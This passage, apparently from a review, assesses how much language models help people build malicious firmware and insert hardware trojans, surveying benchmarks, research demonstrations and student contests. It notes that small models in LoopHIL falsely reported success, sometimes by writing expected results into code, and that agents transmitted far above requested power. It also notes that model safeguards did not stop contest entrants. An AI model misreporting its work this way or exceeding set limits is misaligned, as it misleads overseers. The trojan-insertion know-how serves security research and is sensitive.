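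Another open model, Qwen3.5-27B, passed 9 of 15 runs when it tested its own work. It ran on a single consumer graphics card.

LoopHIL tested six models on four tasks using real radio equipment. Each model tried each task once with ordinary coding tools and once through LoopHIL's own software. The models completed 13 of 24 runs with the ordinary tools and 19 of 24 with LoopHIL's software. The hardest task was to make a low-power tag send packets that a commercial receiver would accept. One model succeeded at it with ordinary tools, and five did with LoopHIL's software.

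Shah and colleagues credit this to having hardware in the loop, but the models in the comparison also had the hardware attached. LoopHIL added ready-made tools for the instruments, automatic checks that named the faulty device, and notes by experts. The experiment can't separate the effects of these additions, but it suggests that instruments are of limited use to an agent that has to work out how to operate them.

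The agents also made mistakes that a beginner might not notice. One detected that the tag's processor was not running but misdiagnosed the cause as a wiring fault. The two smallest models falsely reported success seven times with ordinary tools and four times with LoopHIL, sometimes by writing the expected result into the code. Without LoopHIL's limits, agents transmitted at up to 19 decibels above the requested level on the simplest task, or roughly 80 times the requested power. Five of the six models completed the hardest task with LoopHIL, but only one did when the task also required reducing the tag's power consumption.

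### Notes from experts and notes from models

An agent can get advice in advance instead of feedback. *Skilled AI Agents for Embedded and IoT Systems Development* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, March 2026) presents IoT-SkillsBench, which measures how much this helps. The benchmark has 42 tasks, which use 23 kinds of component, on each of three platforms. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the firmware without guidance, with notes written by a model, or with short notes written by experts. It attempted each of the 378 combinations of task, platform and guidance five times, without seeing the results. A person copied every program onto a real board and watched what happened, which took about 100 hours.

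The table gives the number of tasks solved at the first attempt, with the number solved within five attempts in brackets.

| Guidance | Arduino (of 42) | ESP-IDF (of 42) | Zephyr (of 42) | Total (of 126) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 (42) | 26 (31) | 24 (28) | 87 (101) |
| Written by a model | 39 (41) | 26 (27) | 19 (27) | 84 (95) |
| Written by experts | 41 (42) | 40 (41) | 39 (41) | 120 (124) |

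Expert notes raised first-attempt success from 69 to 95 percent, while model-written notes lowered it slightly, to 67 percent. The expert notes mostly fixed how the code behaved on the device. Of the 39 first attempts that failed without guidance, 28 had compiled. Two tasks remained unsolved even with expert notes and five attempts, and Li and colleagues attribute both failures to the hardware. In one, a clock module that needed 5 volts was unstable on a 3.3-volt board.

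The comparison was uneven. Before writing their notes, the experts saw the code a model had produced for the same tasks, the compiler errors, and what the boards had done. A model wrote the other notes from memory alone, without datasheets (manufacturers' technical descriptions of components) or error logs. Because the experts were partly correcting known mistakes, their notes would probably help less with a task they had not seen. A model given the same records might also have written better notes.

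Research on agents in general also favours expert notes. In a case study in *SoK* (2026), a survey of reusable instructions for agents, curated instructions did better than ones the agents had written for themselves. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) points out, however, that such instructions can mislead an agent when their assumptions don't fit the task.

But notes written by a model can be useful when they are based on the right documents. In *DS2Agent* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents turned datasheets into organized reference material and checked it against the datasheets' own examples. An agent with this material scored 97 out of 100 on questions about ten components, while an agent with only the datasheets scored 87. The largest gain was on questions about timing. Both agents passed all three tests of building a complete working system, but the one with the reference material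 took 44 percent less time.

For someone with no expert to ask, the gap in IoT-SkillsBench matters less than it appears. Advice the model writes for itself from memory is no substitute for an expert. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved all 42 tasks on Arduino within five attempts without any notes, so a person who is free to choose the board can avoid much of the difficulty. Expert notes are also short text files, so one expert can write them for thousands of strangers.

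Newer models seem to need much less of the help that experts' notes provided in March. With only a compiler, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 91 percent of EmbedGym's ESP-IDF tasks and 90 percent of its Zephyr tasks. In IoT-SkillsBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 62 and 57 percent at the first attempt. This is only a rough comparison, because the tasks were different and the newer agent could look up software libraries and correct its compiler errors.

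An expert can also tell whether the device works, which matters because the small models in LoopHIL falsely reported success. Almost anyone can check a lamp or a thermometer, but it is harder to check a radio signal or an exchange of data between two chips.

### How far the results carry over to misuse

Skill at writing ordinary firmware probably carries over to malicious devices better than skill at ordinary circuit design does to hardware trojans. A trojan has to fit inside someone else's large design and pass the owner's checks, while a malicious device can be a small, separate product whose maker chooses the parts and writes all the code. Much of that code does the same jobs as firmware in ordinary devices, and models can now reliably write code for many of those jobs.

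EmbedBench, IoT-SkillsBench, EmbedGym, LoopHIL and the control tasks don't test building a USB accessory, the form that many malicious devices take. *RealEmbedBench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, since one of the 15 open-source projects it draws tasks from is a USB library. But it scores most of the generated code by its similarity to the original instead of running it, so the scores are weak evidence about whether a device would work. One of its headline results, an average pass rate of 16.7 percent for translating code between two operating systems, is based on a single task that one of the six models passed.

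The tasks also precisely described what the device should do and, in most cases, how it was wired. An attacker has to decide what would harm the target before a model can write the firmware. The feedback that helped agents in EmbedGym came from simulated sensors and buttons, but an attacker needs to know how the target's computer or network will respond. If the attacker can't reproduce those conditions, the agent may test only the normal cases and miss the one that matters, as it did in about a third of EmbedGym's remaining failures.

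Harmless tasks also give a model no reason to refuse. A commercial model might refuse to write openly malicious firmware, but it has little reason to refuse a request for one ordinary-looking function. Refusals matter less for open models, and the open models tested in EmbedGym wrote working firmware for most of the tasks on the Arduino boards.

Like the circuit benchmarks, these tests did not measure uplift. The studies of people writing firmware with a model's help give more direct evidence of it. A model adds little for someone satisfied with a ready-made malicious USB product. It could make more difference to someone who wants a device nobody sells and can assemble a few parts but can't program them.

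## Research demonstrations of models inserting hardware trojans

Several university groups have used language models to write trojans into open-source circuits, most of them small, and have published the trojans. One altered processor ran on an FPGA. None of the tests of circuit design or firmware involved asking a model to build anything harmful.

### Early work with GPT-4

*Harnessing the Power of General-Purpose LLMs in Hardware Trojan Design* (Kokolakis, Moschos and Keromytis, 2024) is one of the oldest tests and the most realistic. It used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three open-source designs: two encryption circuits and CVA6, a RISC-V processor that can run Linux. CVA6 has 28,559 lines of code in 96 files, far more than the models of the time could read at once, so much of their help consisted of narrowing the files down to the part relevant to the planned attack.

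The group explored five attacks. For four of them, it stopped at the code changes the model suggested. It carried out the fifth in full, loading the altered processor onto an FPGA board and booting Linux. An ordinary program could then tamper with memory reserved for the operating system and crash the machine.

The trojan needed about 30 of the FPGA's small logic blocks, while the processor needed 72,606. The experiment therefore tests a model's ability to find the right place in a large design more than its ability to write circuits.

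The model's contribution to the result is harder to determine. Kokolakis and colleagues chose the attack, worded each request, and sometimes had to repeat requests several times before getting a useful answer, though they call their method automated. A later paper on a rival tool objects that the method "lacks automation" for this reason. Kokolakis and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one family of models on a small set of designs.

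*SENTAUR* (Bhandari, Sadhukhan and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to produce 17 trojans, 14 in a memory circuit and three in an encryption circuit. The researchers synthesized altered designs and tested them on an FPGA. They also had GPT-4 rewrite a standard research trojan that no longer worked as intended after synthesis, and the new version worked.

*SENTAUR* is the only one of these papers that compares a model's trojans with hand-written ones. The designs with GPT-4's trojans and the designs with hand-written ones had logic block counts within 5 percent of each other. This is weak evidence that the trojans were similar, because each trojan is only a small part of the design, and two trojans of very different quality could produce similar totals. The paper doesn't report how often GPT-4 failed or how long either method took.

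### How one experiment gives several success rates

*Unleashing GHOST* (Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues, 2024) introduced GHOST, a tool that automates trojan insertion, and tested it with GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B on three open designs: a 52-line memory controller, a 430-line serial communication circuit and a 768-line encryption circuit. Each model tried to add three kinds of trojan to each design, for a total of nine attempts per model. GPT-4's success rate was 88.9 percent.

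An attempt had to pass four checks in turn. The code had to compile, the circuit had to keep doing its normal job, the trojan had to work when activated, and it had to keep working after synthesis. The journal version, *Unleashing GHOST* (2025), reports how many attempts survived each check:

| Check passed | GPT-4 (of 9) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (of 9) | Llama 3 70B (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code compiles | 8 | 8 | 8 |
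| Normal function preserved | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Trojan works in simulation | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Trojan survives synthesis | 8 | 5 | 1 |

All three models would have scored 88.9 percent if their code only had to compile, but Llama scored 11.1 percent on the full set of checks. A paper that reports only whether code is valid could therefore greatly overstate a model's ability.

Even the stricter figure for GPT-4 is imprecise. If the nine attempts were independent, eight successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 52 percent to almost 100 percent. In a separate test, Llama made ten attempts on the memory controller, the easiest of the designs. Two passed every check when Llama had the researchers' full set of instructions, and none did when it had only some of them. GHOST's results evidently depended in part on the skill of the people who wrote the instructions.

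Three of the 14 successful trojans would also be poor weapons because, according to the paper's appendix, they would almost certainly trigger on their own within about 10 milliseconds of normal operation. They still counted as successes because none of the four checks measured how long a trojan would stay dormant in use.

*TrojanGYM* (Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment, used the same three designs and added a RISC-V processor. It gave four models 16 tasks each and let them correct errors. About 40 percent of the cases still ended with code that did not compile or that disturbed the circuit's normal function. Claude Opus 4.5, the newest model tested, did best, failing in 25 percent of its cases.

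GPT-4 failed all four tasks on the encryption circuit, although it had succeeded in all three attempts on that circuit in GHOST. Llama 3.3 70B did better than GPT-4, passing at least two of the four tasks, whereas the older Llama 3 had failed all three attempts in GHOST. The two studies used different model versions, instructions and tests, so it isn't clear which result is closer to GPT-4's real ability. Results that vary this much between similar experiments are a poor basis for predicting what an attacker could do.

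### Thousands of trojans as training data

Other researchers have used models to produce trojans for training detection programs, which need many examples to learn from. A dataset from 2024 contains 290 trojans written by ChatGPT-4, ten for each of 29 modules from a simple RISC-V processor, a Bitcoin miner and a cryptocurrency wallet. Its creators ran the code through a program that reports warnings, but did not establish that each trojan would work. They describe the trojans as simple and say that more realistic ones are needed.

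The largest collection is in *TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They started with about 4,000 clean single-module designs and had GPT-4.1 write four versions of each, every version with a different kind of trojan, which produced more than 17,000 altered designs. The paper describes these as validated but reports no test of whether the trojans work as labeled. In one of its comparisons, about 21 percent of the designs failed synthesis. Xiao and colleagues attribute the failures to missing parts of the surrounding circuit, so GPT-4.1 may not have caused them.

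Trojans that nobody is known to have activated may be good enough for training a detector, because the detector has to learn what suspicious code looks like, and code can look suspicious without working. The number of examples hardly matters for judging what a model could do for an attacker, since one trojan that ran on an FPGA is stronger evidence than 17,000 that nobody is known to have activated.

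### CITADEL and the newer models

*CITADEL* (Thangellamudi, Saravanan and colleagues, October 2026) is the most recent of these demonstrations. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5 to put three trojans into each of five designs: two memory circuits, an encryption circuit, a simple processor and a small system with several peripherals. All 15 trojans passed checks much like GHOST's. The code compiled, the design still worked normally on up to 100,000 random inputs, the trojan worked when the researchers activated it, and the design passed synthesis.

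This looks like a clear advance on 2024, and it fits the progress models have made on ordinary circuits. But the 100 percent figure covers 15 finished trojans, and the paper doesn't report how many attempts they took. A person also chose what weakness each trojan would create and which signal it would affect, using a ranked list from the model as advice. In GHOST, the model made more of those choices itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 often produced unstable circuits in the same experiment, so GPT-5's result does not represent 2025 models in general.

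Sreekumar and colleagues used only GPT-4 because they expected GPT-5 to refuse such requests, but Thangellamudi and colleagues obtained all 15 trojans from GPT-5. If refusals lead some researchers to choose older models, the published results will lag behind what the best models can do. None of the demonstrations used a model released in 2026. The early limits on how much code a model could read have also largely disappeared. Those limits shaped the work of Kokolakis and colleagues, and the GHOST paper named them as the main obstacle to larger designs.

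The results of the seven projects can't be placed on one scale:

| Project | Models | Result | What the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokolakis and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | One trojan completed | Worked on an FPGA running Linux |
| Bhandari and colleagues | GPT-4 | 17 trojans, no failure count | Synthesis, with tests on an FPGA |
| ChatGPT-4 dataset | GPT-4 | 290 trojans | Warnings about the code |
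| Faruque and colleagues | Three models | 14 of 27 attempts | Worked in simulation, before and after synthesis |
| Xiao and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | More than 17,000 trojans | No reported test that the trojans work |
| Sreekumar and colleagues | Four models | About 60% of 64 cases | Compiled and kept its normal function |
| Thangellamudi and colleagues | GPT-5 | 15 finished trojans | Worked in simulation, before and after synthesis |

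The projects also count different things, so averaging their figures would be meaningless. GHOST's 14 of 27 is a share of first attempts, TrojanGYM's 60 percent includes cases in which the model corrected its errors, and CITADEL's 15 are completed products.

Trojans written by people don't provide a reliable standard for comparison either. Most research on detection has relied on Trust-Hub, a public collection of trojans made largely by hand. *Trojan Playground* (Sarihi, Patooghy and colleagues, 2023) describes a review in which Krieg tested 83 of these trojans for five properties, including whether the original design was correct, whether the trojan did harm and whether it survived synthesis. Only three had all five. Comparing this result with GHOST's 14 of 27 doesn't show that the models outperformed human experts, because Krieg was looking for flaws in other people's work and used broader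 criteria, while the GHOST team designed its own checks. GHOST's trojans that activate on their own, for example, might well have failed Krieg's test of whether a trojan stays hidden.

### Insertion tools before language models

Tools could insert trojans automatically before researchers tried using language models for the task. *TAINT* (Jyothi, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2017) presented a tool for FPGA designs, although its user still had to select important details by hand. The framework in *An Automated Configurable Trojan Insertion Framework for Dynamic Trust Benchmarks* (Cruz, Huang and colleagues, 2018) let the user set the trojans' properties and generated many variants. MIMIC, the tool in *Automatic Hardware Trojan Insertion using Machine Learning* (2022), learned from a small set of known trojans and could produce many valid new ones for a given design.

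Sarihi and colleagues went further in 2023 by automating the choice of where to place trojans in a circuit. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a score. They also describe an earlier tool that adds trojans to a finished chip layout without any knowledge of what the circuit does. Language models are therefore not the first technology that lets an attacker insert a trojan without understanding the target.

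The older methods also seem able to handle large circuits. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) describes an automated method for circuits with up to millions of connections, and the paper's summary of it mentions no language model. The method's additions imitate the structure of trojans but leave the functions that a user sees unchanged, so it does not show that anyone can automatically produce a harmful trojan at that scale. It does, however, handle designs far larger than GHOST's biggest circuit, which has 768 lines.

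Language models mainly add flexibility. Many older tools work on a circuit after synthesis and choose locations by statistical measures such as how rarely a signal changes. A model can read RTL code, explain what a part of it is for, and write a change to match a plain-language description, so it can aim for a particular effect on a particular design. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *DTjRTL*, also automated insertion in RTL code without a language model, but according to the GHOST paper, the user chooses among predefined settings.

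Language models also need no preparation for each new design. MIMIC and the tool by Sarihi and colleagues require training, and MIMIC is complicated to use. Bhandari and colleagues say a main advantage of GPT-4 is that it needs no learning period. In GHOST, a model returned each altered design in one or two seconds.

Availability matters at least as much for uplift, and most of the older tools that Sarihi and colleagues review are not public. MIMIC's creators never released it, and rebuilding it from the description would take a lot of work. Without a language model, an outsider may realistically have to write the trojan by hand, while a specialist might have access to the older tools or be able to build one. The model therefore helps the outsider more, provided that the outsider can do everything else the attack requires.

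### From a working trojan to uplift

The people in these experiments were hardware security researchers who knew what kinds of change do harm and could tell whether a model had made one. For GHOST and CITADEL, they wrote tests by hand to activate each trojan and checked how the circuit responded. Anyone able to do that could probably write a small trojan without help, as Bhandari and colleagues did for their comparison, so the main benefit of a model to these researchers was probably speed.

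The one or two seconds that GHOST reports is much less than the hours manual work might take, but it covers only the model's response. The paper doesn't report how long the researchers spent on the instructions and hand-written tests, and no project timed specialists doing the whole job with and without a model.

How much the models would help a beginner is the hardest thing to judge from these results. Llama produced eight designs that compiled, but only one contained a trojan that passed every check. A beginner who knew only how to compile the code could not have told which one it was. GPT-4 and GPT-5 did much better in GHOST and CITADEL, and newer agents can run simulations themselves, so this obstacle has probably shrunk, but it is unknown by how much because no beginners took part. A student contest provides some evidence about less experienced people.

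All the groups also started with complete source code for public designs. Information about CVA6 may have been in the models' training data, which would not be the case for a company's private design. All the designs except CVA6 were far smaller than a commercial chip.

The papers mostly don't claim that language models help outsiders. Kokolakis and colleagues assume the attacker is a dishonest employee of a chip company who already knows how to design, simulate and check circuits. They argue that, with a model's help, this could be an engineer who has access to the company's servers but does not work on the targeted chip. GHOST and CITADEL assume the attacker is a company that builds other firms' circuits into a larger chip. GHOST adds that such a company is often short of time and does not fully understand the circuits it receives.

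This is the most plausible case for uplift in the literature. An insider of this kind has the files, tools and general skills but lacks detailed knowledge of one large design, and models are good at explaining unfamiliar code. The FPGA experiment supports this argument, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 helped the researchers find the relevant part of a 28,559-line processor. However, none of the seven projects compared engineers working on an unfamiliar design with and without a model, so the argument remains unproven.

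### Test material that also serves attackers

The researchers say their main purpose is defensive. Trojan detectors need examples for training and testing, and the standard collection is small and, by Krieg's account, mostly flawed. If a detector has seen only a few dozen hand-made trojans, its score on similar ones is weak evidence of how it would handle a new one. Several of the papers report that existing detectors missed many of the trojans the models inserted, which supports the case for better test examples.

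A tool that produces realistic trojans is useful to anyone who wants to insert one, as some of the researchers acknowledge. Bhandari and colleagues write that an adversary could use *SENTAUR* to insert trojans and a designer could use it to add legitimate functions. The 2024 summary of GHOST calls it an "attack framework", while the journal version's summary calls it a tool.

Research groups differ in what they release. On the advice of an institutional compliance office, GHOST provides its altered designs only to researchers whose identity and purpose have been checked. Popryho and colleagues cite the risks of releasing truly malicious designs and leave out step-by-step attack instructions. Other groups have put their code and results online without such limits.

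Restricting the finished designs probably prevents little harm. They are altered copies of small public circuits, and an attacker could use one only against a product that contains the same circuit, and only if they could replace the original code. A general method is more useful to an attacker because it carries over to other designs. Other researchers also need the method to repeat the work, which is worth doing because the results for GPT-4 on the encryption circuit conflict.

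## What people achieved with model help

The people who made those trojans were specialists. The main evidence about less experienced people comes from a student contest, in which two teams of undergraduates who knew little about chip design used language models to plant flaws of medium to high severity in open-source circuits. No teams attempted the same task without a model, so the contest doesn't show how much the models helped.

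### The AI Hardware Attack Challenge

New York University hosts CSAW, a yearly student cybersecurity competition. In 2023 CSAW included an AI Hardware Attack Challenge. In *Lowering the Bar* (2025), Blocklove, Pearce and Karri, whose team organized the challenge, describe two years of entries.

Under the 2023 rules of CSAW's *AI Hardware Attack Challenge*, each team had to pick an open-source design and use generative AI to automate inserting a vulnerability, such as a trojan or a backdoor. The suggested targets included OpenTitan, a security chip, and Ariane, the processor now called CVA6, which Kokolakis and colleagues altered. The changed design had to run in simulation and pass synthesis, and the team had to demonstrate what the flaw did.

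Teams first submitted a plan with early results, then a full report with their simulations, their tools and every exchange with the model. Finalists gave the judges a six-minute talk and answered questions for two minutes. The judges considered how widely used the design was, how severe the flaw was, how well it was hidden, and whether the demonstration showed the claimed effect. They also gave more credit when the model had done more of the work. For severity, they accepted a theoretical score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale from 0 to 10.

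NYU Tandon's page on Hammond Pearce, one of the paper's authors, summarizes the results. The entries included flaws that gave unauthorized access to memory, leaked encryption keys or crashed the system under certain conditions. The most effective entries came from teams that built tools to examine the code, choose a location, and write and insert the trojan with little human involvement. Other teams questioned a model about the design until they understood it and knew where a flaw could go, then wrote fairly simple malicious code. Commercial models' safeguards against malicious requests did not stop the entrants.

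The two undergraduate entries are the best-known result, and later accounts have made the findings sound stronger. NYU Tandon calls the contest's flaws "hard-to-detect", but Brooklyn Eagle's *Brooklyn researchers warn AI can be weaponized to plant flaws* (2025) calls them "undetectable". In their review, *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems*, Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri (2026) say that competitors with minimal hardware expertise used agents to insert "severe Trojans". This seems to merge the finding about undergraduates with the one about teams with automated tools, since NYU Tandon does not say that the undergraduates were among those teams.

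### How much the model contributed

Students were inserting trojans into circuits long before they had language models. CSAW's older hardware contest, the Embedded Security Challenge, has run since 2008, with students playing attackers or defenders. According to NORDTECH (2024), a US technology hub that sponsored the 2024 AI contest, the older contest has generated more than 1,000 trojans, available through Trust-Hub. Krieg's review found that few of the Trust-Hub trojans it tested were sound, so the number doesn't measure quality. But it is hard to argue, given that number, that students needed a model to do this kind of work at all.

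The two undergraduate teams may have been unusual. They chose to enter, and beginners who gave up early would have left no entry to judge. Two successes among three beginner teams would suggest a much lower barrier than two among thirty, but NYU Tandon doesn't report how many beginners tried and failed.

The contest also gave entrants help that a beginner working alone on a company's private chip would not have. In the rules, the organizers made some of an attacker's decisions for them by specifying what kind of flaw to make, suggesting suitable designs, and requiring them to test their work. NORDTECH adds that the organizers encouraged teams in 2024 to use and modify existing tools. As in the laboratory demonstrations, all the designs were open-source.

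A high severity score is weaker evidence of skill than it sounds, because CVSS rates how much damage a flaw could do and how easily someone could exploit it, not how hard it was to create. A flaw made with a few lines in the right part of a security chip's design can score highly. A theoretical score is also calculated as if the altered design were in use, but the students only had to alter their own copies and didn't have to get a trojan past a chip company's engineers or into a product.

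The automated tools succeeded partly because the judging rules favored teams that left more of the work to the model. A team that wrote an excellent trojan by hand, with occasional advice from a chatbot, would have lost points, so the ranking can't show that automated tools produce better trojans than people who use a model as an adviser.

The result still has value despite these objections. Two teams of near-beginners altered a circuit made by other people, got it to run, and demonstrated a harmful effect, which Kokolakis and colleagues had done for only one of their attacks. The entries date from 2023 and 2024, and models have improved greatly at circuit design since then, so similar undergraduates can probably do at least as well now.

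The less automated teams used the model mainly to understand the design, which is probably where it helps a beginner most. Blocklove, who saw the entries, told NYU Tandon that "AI tools definitely simplify the process of adding these vulnerabilities." The claim is plausible, but it rests on judgement rather than measurement.

Blocklove also said that researchers are "getting ahead of problems that don't exist in the real world yet". Blocklove, Pearce and Karri conclude that models need better safeguards and that the industry needs much better tools for verification and security analysis. Those tools would also help against trojans that people write by hand.

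### The people who won

Most of the prize-winners whose backgrounds are public were not beginners. Judging by CSAW's list of winners, all three members of the second-place team in 2023 appear to have also been on the team that won a separate contest on protecting circuit designs.

The 2025 contest set more specific tasks. In the first, described in CSAW's *AI Hardware Attack Challenge 2025* (2025), teams used generative AI to add trojans to an encryption circuit at three levels of difficulty. Software checked that the circuit still did its normal job, and judges examined the rest by hand. Each team could have up to four students and needed an adviser. The timetable gave teams almost three months for the qualifying tasks, and finalists received the last task about three and a half weeks before the winners were announced (CSAW, 2025).

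A team from the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur won, and one from the University of New South Wales came second. CSAW lists two entries in third place. One came from Md Omar Faruque of New Mexico State University, the lead author of GHOST, an already published tool for inserting trojans automatically.

The other came from TitanBreakers, a team of students from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) and the University of Texas at Dallas, with an RPI professor as mentor. RPI's *Team TitanBreakers Places Third in 2025 CSAW AI Hardware Attack Challenges* (2025) describes their work on the final task, which was to alter OpenTitan while keeping it functional under its standard tests. The students read the documentation and code themselves and worked out where secrets might leak or alarms might fail. They then had language models draft tests and small pieces of code, reviewed the drafts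 by hand, and simulated the original and altered versions. They reported four exploitable bugs and implemented trojans.

In this account, the students made the important decisions and the models did much of the routine writing. A team like this would probably have produced something without a model, so the likely benefit was speed. The account doesn't report how long the work took or how many of the models' drafts were wrong.

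In the 2025 Embedded Security Challenge, teams also used language models such as ChatGPT and Gemini to attack a small physical circuit board. They either measured its power use to reveal secrets or disturbed it so that it made a mistake. The task tests whether a model can help people work with real electronics, though it doesn't involve building malicious hardware. NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *CSAW ’25 Adding AI, Subtracting Emerging Threats, Multiplying Cyber Protections* (2026) attributes success to highly specific prompts and concludes that models can become formidable tools "when properly directed by human expertise".

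The team that came second among the American universities fits that conclusion. Its three members were graduate students from a specialist laboratory, according to the University of Florida's *CISE Gator Bytes team places second in global cybersecurity competition* (2025).

### Contests that leave less to people

The 2026 contests restricted what human entrants could do. In May, the hardware security conference HOST held the finals of a two-part contest, whose rules are in IEEE HOST's *AI-based Hardware Attacks (AHA!) Challenge*. In the first week, teams used AI systems to put trojans into a shared design. People could paste in the resulting code but could not change it, and any edits they made to the surrounding code had to follow the AI's instructions. Two days before the start, the organizers demonstrated a basic example of using a model to add and detect a trojan.

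At a Design Automation Conference (DAC) workshop in July, Texas A&M University's *Autonomous LLM Silicon Red-Teaming & Hardware Exploitation Challenge* (2026) went further. It called for agents that could find flaws, insert trojans and undo techniques that disguise a circuit's structure, all with minimal human intervention. The challenge was open to academics and industry engineers. The grading criteria included each agent's success rate and its performance across several designs and kinds of attack. Published scores would be more informative than a list of winners because they would also show the failures.

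CSAW moved its contest to physical hardware in 2026. Teams had to add a trojan to a circuit running on an FPGA board made for teaching hardware security, according to CSAW's *AI Hardware Attack Challenge* (2026). They received the bitstream, the file that configures the FPGA, instead of the RTL code that most researchers and earlier entrants had started from. They had to work out how the circuit operated from the bitstream and some basic documentation and tests. The qualifying round lasted two weeks, and the final, with access to the boards, was planned for 24 hours. The rules barred people from writing the trojan's hardware design or the demonstration of its effect.

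This is closer to the position of an outsider who has a device but not its source code. It still doesn't include getting the altered circuit into equipment someone else uses, and the organizers supplied documentation that the owner of a real target might keep private.

Under the new rules, the contests mostly test the AI system and the tools around it, so they are less useful for measuring how much a model helps a person. They could still provide important evidence about beginners. If an agent can do the technical work alone, its user needs much less knowledge, and a beginner with a copy of it might do nearly as well as the specialists who built it. HOST required teams to publish their systems' source code, so researchers could test this by giving the same agent to people who had no part in building it. Beginners would still have to set up the agent, choose a target and recognize a false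 report of success.

### Using models to find trojans

Models can also help defenders, and people in some of these contests used them to look for trojans. In the second part of the HOST contest, each team had a week to find the trojans in all the other teams' altered designs, using only AI systems. IEEE HOST's *HOST 2026 Awards* (2026) names three winning teams in the hardware hacking competition but gives no detection rates, so we can't tell from it whether the attackers or the defenders did better.

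NDSS Symposium's *Call for Competition Challenges* describes a shorter test for a 2026 workshop. Teams of two or three students would have four hours to analyse circuits containing one or more trojans, using a commercial model of their choice. The circuits would be netlists, which list logic gates and their connections and are much harder for a person to read than RTL code.

A high score in such a contest can be misleading. *AttackonCTF* (Rostami, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied HackTheSilicon, a competition in which entrants look for vulnerabilities in a chip design. Detectors based on language models reached a detection rate of 83 percent by comparing versions of the code rather than reasoning about security. When the researchers rewrote all the code in ways that kept its function but made such comparisons unreliable, detection accuracy fell by 78.6 percent. Rewriting a tenth of the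 code cut accuracy by 50 percent.

Comparing versions is a good way to find a trojan if a clean version exists. A chip company can compare today's code with last month's and ask who made each change, which is a serious obstacle for a dishonest employee. A company that buys a finished circuit block from a supplier may have no clean copy, so a detector that needs one would be of little use. The HOST contest is closer to the first situation, because the teams had worked on the same target before they searched it for trojans.

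### Ordinary hardware projects

Studies of harmless work avoid some of the problems with contests, because they can include people who fail and the participants don't need to want to hack anything. The most relevant early example is *Exploring and Characterizing Large Language Models for Embedded System Development and Debugging* (Englhardt et al., 2023), a study of firmware development. After testing GPT-4 and other models on physical components, the researchers designed a workflow for building devices with a model's help and tried it with 15 people, from novices to experts. One task was to build an environmental sensor that sent its readings by long-range radio. The workflow raised the success rate from 25 to 100 percent, even for people with no experience of hardware or of C and C++, the usual languages for firmware.

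The difference is 75 percentage points, in basic skills that many small malicious devices also require. But with so few people, 25 percent means at most three successes, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. The participants also had a workflow designed by researchers who had already studied where the models went wrong. Someone with only a chatbot might have gained less.

The study is now mainly of historical interest as a test of models. EmbedGym found that agents can write and correct most ordinary firmware with little help, so a beginner now probably depends less on a carefully designed workflow. But the beginner still has to assemble the device and find out why it doesn't work, and a more recent study found problems at that stage.

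Ash and Hu (2026), in *WIP*, studied how one fourth-year electrical engineering student, whom they call Daniel, worked through three problems with GPT-4o's help. They interviewed Daniel and analysed the chat logs.

The first problem was pure software, a machine learning program that kept producing errors. Daniel pasted in the error messages, and the model usually fixed each error on the first attempt. The conversation took 11 prompts over half an hour.

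In the second, Daniel tried to connect a Raspberry Pi Pico, a small microcontroller board, to a chip that lets it exchange data with several components. GPT-4o first attributed the fault to software. Once an error message showed that the computer couldn't reach the board, the model suggested several possible causes, ordered by how hard they seemed to test. Testing the later ones required a spare cable or a second computer, and Daniel had neither. He still hadn't fixed the fault after an hour and ten prompts.

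The third was a simple light circuit powered by an 11.1-volt battery. The model warned that connecting the battery directly could destroy the light, calculated the smallest safe resistance and recommended a slightly larger standard resistor value. It then misunderstood a question about which pin to use, and Daniel had to correct it.

Daniel found the model's information about components accurate and said it made debugging less stressful. The model's description of a radio receiver also showed Daniel that the part could not meet the project's requirements, so the design had to change. But the model lost track of the wiring in long conversations. If Daniel described several components at once, it would assign more than one of them to the same pins. Daniel learned to add one part at a time and restate what was already connected.

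Three conversations with one student are too few to show how often a model helps. Daniel also wasn't a novice, and reported more experience with hardware than with software. A beginner might not have noticed that two components shared a pin. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may keep track of a circuit more reliably. But a chatbot still can't swap a cable, and one that can't inspect the board depends on the user to report what is happening.

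Ash and Hu note that even experts struggle to think of several explanations for a fault, and they see a model's ability to suggest more as a major benefit. The user must still run the tests and interpret the results. Basic electronics skills and equipment therefore matter more to someone building a malicious device than one would guess from the time spent writing code.

Knechtel and colleagues report that in AI-assisted security contests at CSAW, autonomous systems outperformed people on tasks with complicated tools, but beginners strongly preferred a single agent with a strict checklist of prompts. Such a checklist gives beginners knowledge they lack, as the expert notes in IoT-SkillsBench do, so their results may depend as much on what experts have shared as on which model they use.

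Ash and Hu are running a larger controlled study in which several students repair circuits with planted faults. The researchers plan to measure how well the repaired circuits work and how long the students take, and to compare different models.

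## What studies of fabricated chips show about hardware trojans

All the trojans that language models have written so far ran in simulation or on FPGAs. Specialists have put trojans into manufactured chips without a model's help. They built a working malicious processor on an FPGA as early as 2008.

### Three demonstrations by specialists

King and colleagues (2008), in *Designing and Implementing Malicious Hardware*, tested whether a small change to a processor could give an attacker control of the computer that used it. The team, computer scientists at the University of Illinois, had the complete source code of an open-source processor. They ran their altered version on an FPGA and gained full access to the machine. They did this 16 years before Kokolakis and colleagues did something similar with GPT-4's help, so specialists with the source code already had a high chance of success without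 a model.

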